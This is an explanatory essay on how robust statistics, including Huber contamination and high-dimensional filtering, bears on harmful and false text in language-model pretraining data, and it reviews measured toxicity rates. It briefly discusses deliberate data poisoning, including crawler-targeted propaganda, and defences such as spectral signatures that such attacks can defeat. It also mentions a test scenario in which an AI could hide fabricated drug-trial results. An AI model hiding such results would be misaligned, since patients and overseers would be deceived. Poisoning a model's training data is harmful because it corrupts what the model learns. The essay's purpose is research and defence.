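# What robust statistics implies about harmful content in pretraining data

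## Pretraining data as a contaminated sample

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, they learn from a corpus of web pages, books, code and academic papers that can run to trillions of words. Some of this text is hateful, some explains how to commit crimes, and some is false. Robust statistics, which took its modern form in the 1960s, studies what one can still learn from a sample when an unknown part of it comes from the wrong source. Its basic model fits a web corpus fairly well. Applied to pretraining, it raises the question of whether the influence of bad text depends on its overall share of the corpus, on how concentrated it is in certain kinds of context, or on its absolute amount.

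### Pretraining, post-training and dispositions

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that this token becomes slightly more probable. Over a whole corpus, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

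L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where θ stands for the parameters and x_t for the token at position t. Nothing in the formula separates a sentence worth imitating from one that is not. A slur in a forum post counts for as much as any other token.

This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations, on preferences between answers, or on rewards for good results. Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, for example, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens and post-trained it on 300,000 short conversations. They build on the hypothesis that a model learns to simulate many personas in pretraining, and that post-training assembles the assistant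 from pieces of them. A persona here means the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. If the hypothesis is right, harmful text matters for the speakers a model learns to imitate from it, as well as for the information it contains.

A disposition is how a model tends to act in a class of situations, as distinct from what it knows or can do. *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of AI safety research priorities from an international conference, makes this distinction when it calls for assessing both dangerous capabilities and propensities, another word for dispositions. In one test of dispositions, Minder and colleagues use a story in which an AI system discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. The system can either report the results or hide them so that patients keep the drug, and the researchers compare the probabilities that a model gives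 to the two choices. Two models that understand the story equally well might still favor different choices.

### Huber's model and the web corpus

The usual starting point in robust statistics is the Huber contamination model, after the statistician Peter Huber, who proposed it in 1964. *Error bounds of Median-of-means estimators with VC-dimension* (2024) gives it in its standard form:

P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εQ.

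Each sample comes from P, the clean distribution that the statistician wants to learn about, with probability 1 − ε, and from a contaminating distribution Q with probability ε. Q can be any distribution. The statistician sees the samples but not which distribution each one came from.

In a web corpus, the natural sample is a document. P is then the text one wants the model to learn from, Q is the harmful or false text mixed into it, and ε, the contamination rate, is the share of the training data that comes from Q. That share depends on whether one counts documents or tokens. In the corpus that Minder and colleagues used, a classifier marked 4.7% of the distinct documents as harmful, but those documents made up 5.5% of the training tokens, because the token share also reflects length and repeated copies. Repetition also breaks the assumption that the samples are independent draws, since a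 page that appears a thousand times is one draw copied a thousand times. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of ten training corpora, found that about half the documents in the RedPajama corpus are duplicates.

The formula limits how far contamination can shift the data as a whole. Subtracting P from both sides gives P_ε − P = ε(Q − P). The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, so the distance between the corpus and the clean distribution is ε times the distance between Q and P, and therefore at most ε. But not every distribution within ε of P fits Huber's model. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) explains that a distribution can also be this close to P because data has been removed, which Huber's model doesn't allow because it only adds data.

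Real corpora contain harmful text and also lack harmless text that filters removed. The developers of C4, a widely used corpus built from a 2019 snapshot of the web, dropped every page that contained an entry from a list of bad words. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the English part of C4 leans heavily towards Wikipedia articles, patents and US news. Huber's model has a term for the insults that stayed in the corpus but not for the harmless pages that were removed.

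### Background text and adversaries

A harsher model, adversarial or "strong" contamination, replaces the coin with an opponent. Bahng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust Statistics*, notes on a lecture by Sam Hopkins at MIT, set it out as a procedure. Nature draws n clean samples. An adversary with unlimited computing power receives the full list, knows which algorithm the learner will run, and replaces any εn of the points with whatever it likes. The learner gets the altered list. (Terminology varies: Bahng and Zhang attach Huber's name to this strong model and call Huber's own version an additive mixture.)

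Oblivious contamination lies between the two, since the adversary must choose its corruptions before it sees the samples. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) compares the three definitions. Huber's is the weakest, because each corrupted point is an independent draw from a single distribution. The adversary may choose that distribution based on the learner's algorithm and on P, but it cannot react to the particular sample or delete anything from it.

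How much an adversary gains from seeing the sample depends on the task. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that for a broad range of problems an adversary who sees the sample can achieve no more than one who does not, and the result covers Huber's model and its adaptive version. According to Bahng and Zhang, however, the learner may need many more samples for this equivalence to hold. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* finds sharp gaps between the numbers of samples needed against the two adversaries. A web corpus may be large enough to supply the extra samples, but only for behaviour that most of the corpus bears on.

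Most harmful text on the web did not come from an adversary in this sense. Someone who posted abuse on a forum in 2009 was writing for other people on the forum and knew nothing about a training algorithm or the rest of the corpus. That makes background text milder than the worst case under any of these definitions, but it is still more structured than random noise. Typing errors have no common direction and tend to cancel out, while harmful text is coherent, repeats the same targets and attitudes, and is concentrated in particular places. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites one measurement of this clustering in a collection of translated web pages in 119 languages. Pornographic material made up more than 10% of the content for 11 of the languages, and as much as 24% for some language pairs. A guarantee that holds for every possible Q also holds for text like this, though it may be far too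 pessimistic.

Some people do publish text with crawlers in mind. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) mentions the Moscow-based Pravda network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and flooded search results and web crawlers with pro-Kremlin material. The tool Nepenthes is cruder. It traps crawlers in a maze of machine-generated nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a search for its output in FineWeb, a large public corpus built from Common Crawl, the nonprofit web archive that supplies much of the text for language models. The search found one maze page in two monthly crawls totaling more than 443 million documents. A language filter had let the page's text through, rating it as English with a confidence of 0.985.

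### Where the mapping strains

Huber's model assumes that each sample comes from either P or Q. Text is hard to divide this way, partly because harmfulness and falsehood are separate properties. A guide to financial fraud does damage because it is accurate, while a novel is full of false statements and harms nobody. Someone who wants an honest model would therefore define Q differently from someone who wants a harmless one, and they would get different contamination rates from the same corpus.

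A document about cruelty may also condemn it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) therefore sort pages into safe, topical and toxic. A topical page discusses a harm without promoting it, as a medical article on suicide prevention does, while a toxic page promotes or facilitates the harm. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply. Their classifier had the most trouble with pages that report someone's hateful statement, offensive words included, without endorsing it. Single words are even weaker evidence. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) points out that swear words often express closeness between speakers, and mentions of identity groups can trigger a detector just as slurs do.

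The deepest difficulty is defining P. In Huber's setting, the clean distribution is a fact about the world, such as the true distribution of measurements from a working instrument. Web text has no comparable clean distribution. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) concede that one could defend Common Crawl as an accurate portrait of modern discourse, hate speech included, but say it is debatable whether models should be trained on that discourse. They add that the portrait is skewed towards younger English speakers in rich countries. If P is defined as what people post online, ε is zero, however harmful the posts. ε can exceed zero only once somebody decides what a model should learn from. Corpus builders routinely make that decision. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) notes that the curators of the Pile, a corpus from 22 hand-picked sources, excluded some candidate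 sources as too toxic or explicit.

P is a choice, and ε measures a corpus against that choice, so a reader can learn very little from a contamination rate without a definition of P. The framework is still useful, because a developer who has settled on a P can ask how far the rest of the data pulls a model away from it.

### What the measurements found

Luccioni and Viviano looked for hate speech in a random 1% of the files in the late-2020 Common Crawl, which came to 5.8 million pages after they selected by language. HateSonar, a simple statistical classifier trained on tweets and forum posts, flagged 4.02% of the pages. DELIMIT, a neural classifier trained on social media, flagged 5.24%. When they used a list of hateful words and phrases instead, 6.38% of the pages had at least three matches. Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort a million pages each from Common Crawl,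 C4 and FineWeb, with a long prompt covering five kinds of harm. Minder and colleagues scored the Dolma 3 mix, an open training corpus, with SafeLM, a classifier that grades documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe).

| Work | Corpus and sample | Definition and method | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luccioni and Viviano | Common Crawl, 5.8 million pages | Hate speech, HateSonar | 4.02% |
| | | Hate speech, DELIMIT | 5.24% |
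| | | Hateful phrases: at least 1 / 3 / 10 | 17.78% / 6.38% / 1.16% |
| | | Sexual phrases: at least 1 / 3 / 10 | 2.36% / 1.36% / 0.73% |
| Mendu and colleagues | Common Crawl, 1 million pages | Toxic / topical, GPT-4o prompt | 4.1% / 3.4% |
| | C4, 1 million pages | Same | 2.1% / 6.8% |
| | FineWeb, 1 million pages | Same | 3.9% / 10.6% |
| Minder and colleagues | Dolma 3 mix, pool of 1.15 trillion tokens | SafeLM score of at least 1 / 3 / 5 | 22.6% / 4.7% / 1.0% |

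The totals cluster around 4 or 5%, but they cover different kinds of content. Luccioni and Viviano's three detectors flagged similar amounts of content but different pages. The word list picked up racial slurs, HateSonar also flagged debates about racial supremacy, and many of DELIMIT's hits were pornography that mentioned violence against ethnic groups. Mendu and colleagues put toxic pages about hate and violence at only 0.2% of Common Crawl, a twentieth of Luccioni and Viviano's lowest estimate. Adding the topical pages in that category brings the figure to 1.4%, still well below that estimate. Their toxic total reaches 4.1% mainly because more than half of it is sexual content.

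The measured contamination rate depends on the threshold as much as on the subject. Raising the threshold from one hateful phrase to ten lowers the rate for the same 5.8 million pages from 17.78% to 1.16%. The definition of contamination can also change which dataset ranks as cleaner. FineWeb is slightly cleaner than raw Common Crawl when only toxic pages count, but much more contaminated when topical pages count too, at up to 14.5% against 7.5%. This is because FineWeb's quality filters favour news, health and law, where people write about terrible things in order to report or prevent them.

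Averaging toxicity scores across a document can also hide a few vicious lines in a long page. *BeanCounter* (2024) describes a method that scores each line and then takes the mean, and cites a rate of 0.2% for a corpus that Touvron and colleagues assembled for Meta's Llama models. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) scores individual sentences instead, and reports that 9.1% of a sample of 100,000 sentences from books were toxic. *Multimodal datasets* reports the highest of these rates, 15.5%, from a study that classed 155 million of a billion Common Crawl addresses as sensitive. That study took its definition from European data protection law, whose sensitive categories include health and religion.

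*What's In My Big Data?* shows how much estimates from two methods can differ across a wider range of corpora. An automatic classifier labeled between 1% and 16.5% of documents as toxic, depending on the corpus, while a word-based taxonomy labeled between 0.01% and 16.6%. The taxonomy's lowest figures may be too low, because if a corpus builder has already used a word list to delete pages, a similar list will find almost nothing, however much toxic content remains.

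Then there is plain classifier error. Suppose a detector catches a fraction r of the harmful documents and wrongly flags a fraction f of the clean ones. The share it reports is

εr + (1 − ε)f,

and when ε is small the second term can swamp the first. With ε at 1%, r at 80% and f at 3%, the detector reports about 3.8%, and nearly four in five of its hits are innocent. Something like this happened with SafeLM. Minder and colleagues had a stronger model re-grade 975 documents that the classifier had called severe. It confirmed 2.7% of them and judged 61% benign, among them domain registration records, source code and chemical safety sheets. It also lowered the grade of 85% of the documents that SafeLM had placed at level 3, the lowest level they counted as harmful. On those figures, at most about 1.8% of the corpus consists of flagged documents that deserve the label, rather than 4.7%. The audit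 did not look for harmful documents that SafeLM had missed, so the true rate could still be higher. Minder and colleagues knew they were casting a wide net, and did so on purpose, since a false alarm cost them little.

The GPT-4o prompt did better. On 491 pages labelled by experts, 87% of the pages it flagged as toxic were toxic, and it flagged 79% of the toxic pages. But Mendu and colleagues had chosen those pages to represent every kind of harm. In a random sample, clean pages outnumber toxic ones by more than twenty to one, so the same false positive rate would mean that a larger share of the flagged pages were clean.

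Small percentages still amount to a lot of text. *RedSage* (2026) reports that FineWeb has about 24.5 billion documents and 17.2 trillion tokens. If the sample of a million pages is representative, the 3.9% that are toxic correspond to about 950 million documents, and the 0.3% that promote hate or violence correspond to more than 70 million.

### Why false text is harder to count

No comparable figure exists for falsehood. The closest category in these surveys is what Mendu and colleagues call ideological harm, which covers disinformation, conspiracy theories and bias. Toxic content in this category makes up between 0.2% and 0.6% of pages. The category excludes ordinary errors, such as wrong dates, misremembered doses and outdated textbooks. Even for the content it covers, the figure is uncertain, because the GPT-4o prompt found only 57% of the toxic pages, its lowest score for any of the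 five categories.

Hatefulness is usually recognizable from the text alone, but detecting falsehood takes knowledge from outside the document, because a false sentence can have the same vocabulary, grammar and tone as a true one. Altemir Marinas and colleagues made whole training corpora searchable and, in one test, searched an educational selection from FineWeb for the phrase "vaccines cause autism". Judging by the extracts they print, only one of the top five exact matches asserts the claim. Another reports a court ruling against it, a third rejects it in answer to a question, and a fourth lists the questions before a court. The fifth is an Associated Press report on parents' lawsuits, reposted on Infowars, a site notorious for conspiracy theories. A filter could not have identified the false pages from either the phrase or the site's reputation.

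Random sampling can also miss falsehoods, which are often narrow. A sample of a million pages is large enough to measure a common kind of content, and would estimate a true rate of 0.2% to within about a hundredth of a percentage point. But if a thousand pages in FineWeb all pushed the same invented fact, the expected number in that sample would be 0.04. Altemir Marinas and colleagues built their index partly because a sample can miss such rare clusters, but a search engine finds them only for somebody who already knows which claim to look for.

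### Why the data cannot reveal ε

Better statistics cannot replace the definitions, because even a very large corpus does not determine its own contamination rate, ε. Suppose that a tenth of the pages in a corpus contain insults. If clean text never contains insults and contaminating text always does, ε is 10%. If one clean page in twenty also contains an insult, ε is about 5.3%. If a tenth of clean pages contain insults, ε could be zero. The corpus would look exactly the same in all three cases. Another billion pages would make the estimate of a tenth more precise, but would not help determine which case is true.

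*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) gives the general construction. In the notation used for Huber's model, take any δ between 0 and ε and move that much of Q into the clean part:

P_ε = (1 − ε + δ)P′ + (ε − δ)Q, where P′ = [(1 − ε)P + δQ] / (1 − ε + δ).

Multiplying out gives back the original mixture. The new account has a lower contamination rate, but its clean distribution includes a little of the contamination, and we cannot distinguish the two accounts from any observations. Since Q can be any distribution, we can also move some ordinary text from P into Q to get a higher rate.

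Knowing the shape of P rules out only the first of these routes. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, study the case where the clean data follow a bell curve and only its centre is unknown. The contamination rate ε is still unidentifiable there, because Q is unrestricted. The median still estimates the centre, but its error depends on ε, so a statistician who does not know ε cannot use the standard interval to say how large that error may be. Luo and Gao construct an interval that works without knowledge of ε. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) describes the disadvantage of not knowing ε as significant, and *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) finds the problem substantially harder than when ε is known.

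The data determine ε, the contaminated share, only if we assume something about Q, the distribution of the contamination. *Parameter recovery in two-component contamination mixtures* (2016) shows that the share can be recovered when the clean density is known and the contamination is a shifted copy of it. That assumption is too strong for pretraining data, because hate speech differs from encyclopedia text by more than a shift.

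A weaker approach starts from examples of Q, such as pages that people have marked as harmful. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) explains how such examples limit the possible values of ε. For each kind of page that occurs in Q, we can divide its frequency in the corpus by its frequency in Q. The smallest of these ratios is the largest share of the corpus that could come from Q. In the insults example, every contaminating page contains an insult and so does a tenth of the corpus, so ε can be at most 10%. This maximum is the true value only if the clean distribution does not itself contain a portion of Q, a condition statisticians call irreducibility. That is believable for graphic pornography, which has features that almost no acceptable page shares, but much less believable for misinformation in the style of ordinary health advice.

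Every measured rate relies on an assumption of this sort, stated or not. Using a word list assumes that Q is the text containing those words, and using a classifier assumes that Q resembles the classifier's training examples. Even checking a classifier for fairness can require an assumption about the quantity being measured. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus, tested whether its toxicity classifier was harsher on some countries' varieties of English than on others. It compared how often the classifier flagged Reddit comments from different national communities, and interpreting the result required assuming that the real share of toxic comments was roughly the same in each.

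## What robust estimation guarantees at a given contamination rate

Suppose five measurements of the same rod are 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12 centimetres. The mean is 10.4 and the median, the middle value, is 10. If someone types the last measurement as 1,200, the mean rises to 248 and the median stays at 10. One bad value can move the mean any distance because the mean adds up all the values, but it can shift the median, which depends only on their order, by no more than a place or so in that order.

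The breakdown point is the smallest contamination rate at which bad data can move an estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean of n samples it is 1/n, which is practically zero, and for the median it is one half. No method can go beyond one half in general because, as Bahng and Zhang explain, an adversary who controls half the sample can mix two distributions in equal parts, leaving no way to tell which was the clean one.

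The influence function measures the effect of a tiny amount of contamination at a single value x. Let T(P) be the value that an estimator settles on with unlimited data from P, and let δ_x be a distribution that always produces x. Then

IF(x) = lim_{t→0} [T((1 − t)P + tδ_x) − T(P)] / t.

The influence function of the mean at a point x is x minus the clean mean, so its size grows without limit as x moves away. For the median of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the influence function is about 1.25 for every x above the centre and about −1.25 for every x below it, however far away x is.

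The breakdown point is the contamination rate at which an estimate becomes worthless, but it doesn't measure the error at lower rates. It also works poorly for bounded quantities, such as the probability that a model insults a user, which can't move arbitrarily far because it must stay between 0 and 1. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2017) therefore defines a δ-breakdown point, the smallest contamination rate ε at which contamination can move an estimate by more than a chosen amount δ. The paper also compares estimators on simulated ten-dimensional data, in one scenario with all the contamination at a single distant point. There, a standard method that estimates the spread of the data from the most compact half of the sample held steady up to a contamination rate of 16% and then failed abruptly, while the error of the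 paper's proposed estimator rose gradually.

### The median's worst case

The size of the error is easy to work out for the median. Let the clean data follow a bell curve with centre 0 and standard deviation 1. Under Huber's model, the most damaging contamination lies entirely on one side, say far to the right. Half of all the data then lies to the left of the median t, and all of that half is clean, so

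(1 − ε)Φ(t) = 1/2, which gives t = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε))),

where Φ(t) is the share of the bell curve below t. The worst error is about 0.013 standard deviations at ε = 1%, 0.066 at 5%, 0.14 at 10% and 0.43 at 25%. For small ε it is roughly 1.25ε, as the influence function would suggest. The mean has no such limit. If the contamination sits 100 standard deviations out, a rate of 1% moves the mean by a full standard deviation.

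An adversary who replaces clean points, rather than only adding bad ones, can shift the median about twice as far. Adding a point on the right changes the difference between the number of points on each side by one, and moving a point from the left to the right changes it by two. The worst error at contamination rate ε is then Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε) standard deviations, which is 0.025 at 1% and 0.25 at 10%.

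Under Huber's model, no method has a smaller worst-case error than the median here, even with unlimited data. The proof constructs two clean distributions that contamination can make identical. Take P₁ and P₂ with densities p₁ and p₂, and suppose that the total variation distance between them is τ = ε/(1 − ε). Contaminate P₁ with whatever P₂ has in excess of it, so that the contaminating density is q₁ = max(p₂ − p₁, 0)/τ. Contaminate P₂ in the same way with the excess of P₁. The total variation distance is the total size of each excess, so dividing by τ makes each a proper distribution. Since (1 − ε)τ = ε, the first mixture is

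(1 − ε)p₁ + εq₁ = (1 − ε)[p₁ + max(p₂ − p₁, 0)] = (1 − ε) max(p₁, p₂).

The second mixture is the same distribution as the first. Anyone who sees the data can learn that distribution, but cannot tell whether it came from contaminating P₁ or P₂.

For two bell curves with centres δ apart, the total variation distance is 2Φ(δ/2) − 1. Setting this equal to ε/(1 − ε) gives Φ(δ/2) = 1/(2(1 − ε)), so δ/2 equals the median's worst error. At a contamination rate of 10%, clean data centred at 0 and clean data centred at 0.28 can produce the same mixture. Any method must give the same answer in both cases, so it is off by at least 0.14 in one of them. The median lands halfway between the two centres.

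Sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, because more data gives a more precise estimate of the mixture. But both explanations fit the mixture perfectly, so more data doesn't reduce the error due to contamination.

### The general bound

The argument also works for problems other than finding a centre. Suppose that a parameter θ describes the clean distribution P_θ, and that a loss L(θ₁, θ₂) measures how serious it is to mistake one parameter for another. The modulus of continuity is the largest loss between two parameters whose distributions are close enough for contamination to hide the difference:

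ω(ε) = sup { L(θ₁, θ₂) : TV(P_θ₁, P_θ₂) ≤ ε/(1 − ε) },

where TV is the total variation distance. Chen and colleagues prove that the minimax error, the error of the best possible method in the worst case it can face, is at least of the order of the larger of two quantities: the minimax error with clean data, and ω(ε). They call ω(ε) the price of robustness. If ω(ε) stays above zero, no amount of data brings the error to zero.

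Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, show that a method can reach this limit when the loss is the squared total variation distance. Up to a constant factor, and under mild conditions, the minimax error is

max { min_δ [ log M(δ)/n + δ² ], ε² }.

Here M(δ) is the length of the shortest list of candidates for which every possible clean distribution is within distance δ of some candidate. The inner minimum is the usual clean-data rate. A longer list contains a candidate closer to the truth, but choosing among more candidates takes more data. Contamination adds the ε² term, which corresponds to an unsquared error of order ε.

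To choose from the list, one has to compare candidates in pairs without letting a few bad samples determine the result. The classical comparison of P₀ with P₁ multiplies the likelihood ratios p₁(x)/p₀(x) of all the samples, so one sample that is almost impossible under P₀ can outweigh thousands of others. Huber clipped each ratio, raising values below a lower limit c to c and reducing values above an upper limit C to C. This clipped likelihood ratio test minimizes the worst-case error, but its limits depend on ε, which cannot be determined from the data.

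Chen and colleagues instead use a test that doesn't require ε. To compare two candidate distributions, P₀ and P₁, they take the region where P₀ has the higher density and measure the share of the n samples that fall in it. They favour the candidate whose predicted share is closer to the observed one. A single sample can change the observed share by at most 1/n, however extreme it is. If the two candidates are more than 2ε apart in total variation, the probability of a wrong choice falls exponentially with n. The final estimate is the candidate that wins the most comparisons.

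The theorem describes what the data allow, but it doesn't give a practical way to train a model with billions of parameters, because the list of candidates would be impossibly long. The constant hidden in "of order ε" also weakens the guarantee at realistic contamination rates. The proof rules out only errors larger than about eight times ε, so at ε = 5% it still permits a total variation error of 40%. Better constants are possible in particular problems, as the median shows.

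The formula also implies that contamination makes little difference while ε is below √(p/n), because the squared error in estimating the centre of a bell curve in p dimensions is of order p/n even with clean data. With 100 dimensions and a million samples, this threshold is 1%, or 10,000 bad samples, if we ignore constants. With 100 million samples it is 0.1%, or 100,000 bad samples. As the dataset grows, the tolerable number of bad samples rises but their tolerable share falls. A fixed number of bad samples matters less as clean data accumulates. In this theory, contamination affects average error through the share of bad samples, and their absolute number has no special role.

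### Outliers that look ordinary one at a time

Robust estimation is much harder when each sample consists of many numbers. Suppose each sample has d coordinates, and each coordinate follows its own bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The squared deviations add up to about d, so a typical clean sample lies about √d from the centre, or 100 when d is 10,000. An adversary can place all the bad samples at this distance in the same direction. Each one passes a check on its distance from the centre, but together they move the mean by ε√d, where ε is the contamination rate. In this example, a contamination rate of 1% moves the mean by one standard deviation.

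Taking the median of each coordinate separately keeps the error in every coordinate to the order of ε, but these errors can add up to ε√d over all d coordinates. Tukey's median is the deepest point in the data, where a point is deep if every flat cut through it leaves a large share of the samples on each side. Its error is of order √(d/n) + ε, so the contamination term doesn't grow with the dimension. But computing it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in high dimensions, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty with their own estimator, which they recommend in practice only up to about ten dimensions.

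Until 2016, according to Kamath (2024) in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, every known method either took time exponential in the dimension or had an error that grew polynomially with it. Huber complained in 1997 that recent proposals with good theoretical guarantees seemed unusable even for "a 2000 by 50 matrix or so". Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm whose contamination error does not depend on the dimension. Lai, Rao and Vempala independently found an efficient algorithm in the same year, with an error that grows very slowly with the dimension.

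These algorithms rely on the fact that outliers cannot move the mean far without also stretching the data. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* gives the calculation. If a share ε of the samples moves the mean by δ in some direction, those samples must lie about δ/ε from the centre in that direction, on average. They then add at least

ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance in that direction. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, δ is 1 and ε is 1%, so the outliers add 100 to a variance that should be 1. Even a shift of 0.1 would double the variance. A shift of 0.02 would add only 0.04, and at about this size the damage becomes hard to distinguish from what the tails of the clean data can do.

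The most practical of these algorithms, the filter, first finds the direction in which the samples have the greatest variance. If that variance is close to what clean data would have, the ordinary mean must be close to the true mean, and the algorithm returns it. Otherwise, it measures how far each sample lies from the center along that direction, finds a distance beyond which there are far more samples than a bell curve would produce, and removes the samples beyond it. It then repeats the process with the remaining samples. The filter removes some clean samples too, but the proof only requires that it remove more bad samples than good ones. Outliers scattered in random directions can stay, since their effects on the mean largely cancel out.

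The filter requires the clean data to be stable, meaning that removing any small part of it hardly changes its mean or its variance in any direction. A large enough sample from a bell curve has this property. The strongest guarantees also require knowing what the clean variance should be. Text would be difficult because recipes, source code and court rulings differ systematically, so even a corpus without harmful content would have directions of high variance. A filter that assumed a single bell curve might therefore remove an unusual but legitimate kind of writing.

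Bahng and Zhang describe a defence called spectral signatures, which applies the same idea inside a neural network. It flags training examples whose internal representations stand out along the directions of greatest variation. They note that it fails against attacks that distort the representations, because the bad examples then no longer stand out. They also list as an open question whether anyone can learn a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, with provable guarantees under adversarial contamination.

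Efficient algorithms may also have a slightly larger unavoidable error. The 2016 algorithm has a contamination error of order ε√log(1/ε), compared with ε for Tukey's median, and Kamath cites evidence that no efficient method can avoid the extra factor. At ε = 1%, that factor is about two. A more serious limitation is that these models differ greatly from real training. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that most theory on the gap between what is statistically possible and what is computable deals with simple models and independent observations, often without contamination. How such gaps appear in deep learning is still an open question.

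### When a small contamination rate means a small error

These results support a reassuring reading of the contamination rates measured in web text. If about 5% of a corpus is bad, and the error is of the order of the contamination rate, the bad text can only slightly change what we learn about the clean text. In the bell-curve example, the error at 5% contamination was at most 0.066 standard deviations, whatever the contamination looked like. This reading depends on the method, the structure of the clean distribution P, and a loss that averages over the whole distribution.

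Using a robust method matters most for quantities that can take extreme values, such as a mistyped measurement, and less for frequencies. Each bad sample adds only one to a count, so its effect is limited. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (Bateni and Dalalyan, 2019) studies how to estimate the probabilities of a fixed set of outcomes, such as votes for different candidates or the next token in a text. It proves that counting how often each outcome occurs achieves the minimax rate, even under adversarial contamination. If at most s outcomes have positive probability, the total variation error from n samples at contamination rate ε is of order √(s/n) + ε.

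In general, no method can improve on the ε term that simple methods achieve. If insults never occur in clean text and make up 1% of the corpus, counting will estimate their probability at 1% instead of 0. Pretraining isn't robust either, because it trains a model to predict the bad text along with the rest.

The structure of P determines how quickly the error grows with ε. Suppose 99% of the data are 0 and the other 1% are 10. The tens could all be contamination, which would make the clean mean 0, or all be genuine, which would make it 0.1. The clean variance is below 1 in both cases, so knowing that it is at most 1 doesn't distinguish them, and any estimate must be off by at least 0.05 in one case. Assuming the clean data follow a bell curve would rule out the second case, because a bell curve almost never produces a value ten standard deviations from its centre.

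*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* gives the best possible error in estimating a mean under several assumptions. The figures below omit constant factors and assume unlimited data, with the clean data having a standard deviation of at most 1 in every direction.

| Assumption about the clean data | Order of the error | ε = 1% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | ε | 0.010 | 0.10 |
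| Tails no heavier than a bell curve's | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 | 0.15 |
| Bounded fourth moment | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 | 0.18 |
| Bounded variance only | √ε | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Without any assumptions, the error has no limit. If the tens in the example above were millions, the two possible means would be 10,000 apart. Bahng and Zhang use a similar argument to show that, without assumptions, even 1% contamination makes it impossible to estimate the mean. Rare but legitimate text raises the same problem, so the definition of P has to cover it from the start.

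The choice of loss can change the guarantee just as much. In total variation, a rise in an outcome's probability from 0 to 1% is an error of only 0.01. The Hellinger distance is more sensitive to rare outcomes because it compares the square roots of probabilities, so the same rise counts as about 0.1. Bateni and Dalalyan find that the contamination error in this distance is of order √ε in general, and that counting is still the best possible method up to a constant.

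A loss that looks at the worst point can be more demanding too. Chen and colleagues consider the problem of estimating a smooth curve from noisy observations when the loss is the largest error anywhere on the curve. Contamination can hide a change in the curve if the change is small overall, even if it is tall in one place. Suppose that the smoothness of the curve allows a bump of width h to have a height of about h^β, where a larger β means a smoother curve. The overall size of the bump, measured by the square root of its total squared height, is about h^β · h^(1/2). Contamination at rate ε can hide it if this size is about ε, which makes its height about

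ε^(2β/(2β+1)).

With β = 1 and ε = 1%, this comes to 0.046, several times the 0.01 that an average measure would give. The gap is wider for rougher curves. An average guarantee therefore allows large errors in a small region, which is where someone planting data on purpose would want them. Even a total variation error of 1% can make an event that should happen once in ten thousand cases happen about once in a hundred.

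## What a language model learns from a contaminated mixture

Pretraining is a form of maximum likelihood estimation, which looks for the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Lowering the cross-entropy loss and raising the probability of the corpus amount to the same thing, because the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. With unlimited data, the average loss per document is

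H(P_ε) + KL(P_ε ‖ p_θ).

The entropy H(P_ε) measures how unpredictable the mixture is and does not depend on the model's parameters. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution p_θ is from P_ε, and it is zero only when the two agree. The best possible fit is therefore the whole mixture P_ε, including the contaminating text.

The logarithm also makes it costly to ignore rare text. Suppose that contaminating documents make up 0.1% of a corpus and look nothing like the clean ones. A model that reproduces each kind perfectly, but gives the contaminating kind a total probability of s instead of ε, has an extra loss per document of

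ε ln(ε/s) + (1 − ε) ln((1 − ε)/(1 − s)).

This is about 0.006 when s is one in a million, and it grows without bound as s approaches zero. Huber's clipped likelihood ratio test limits how much a single sample can contribute, but the ordinary loss has no such limit.

The effect of this lack of robustness depends on how flexible the model is. Fitting a single bell curve by maximum likelihood puts its centre at the mean, so outliers pull it away from the clean data. A language model can make different predictions in different contexts, so it can learn both an encyclopedia and a hate forum instead of a compromise between them. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes a language model as a smoothed version of the distribution of text that its many authors produce. The smoothing matters for rare sources, because an extra loss of 0.006 is tiny beside the total loss on a long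 document, and a model of limited size may reproduce such a source badly.

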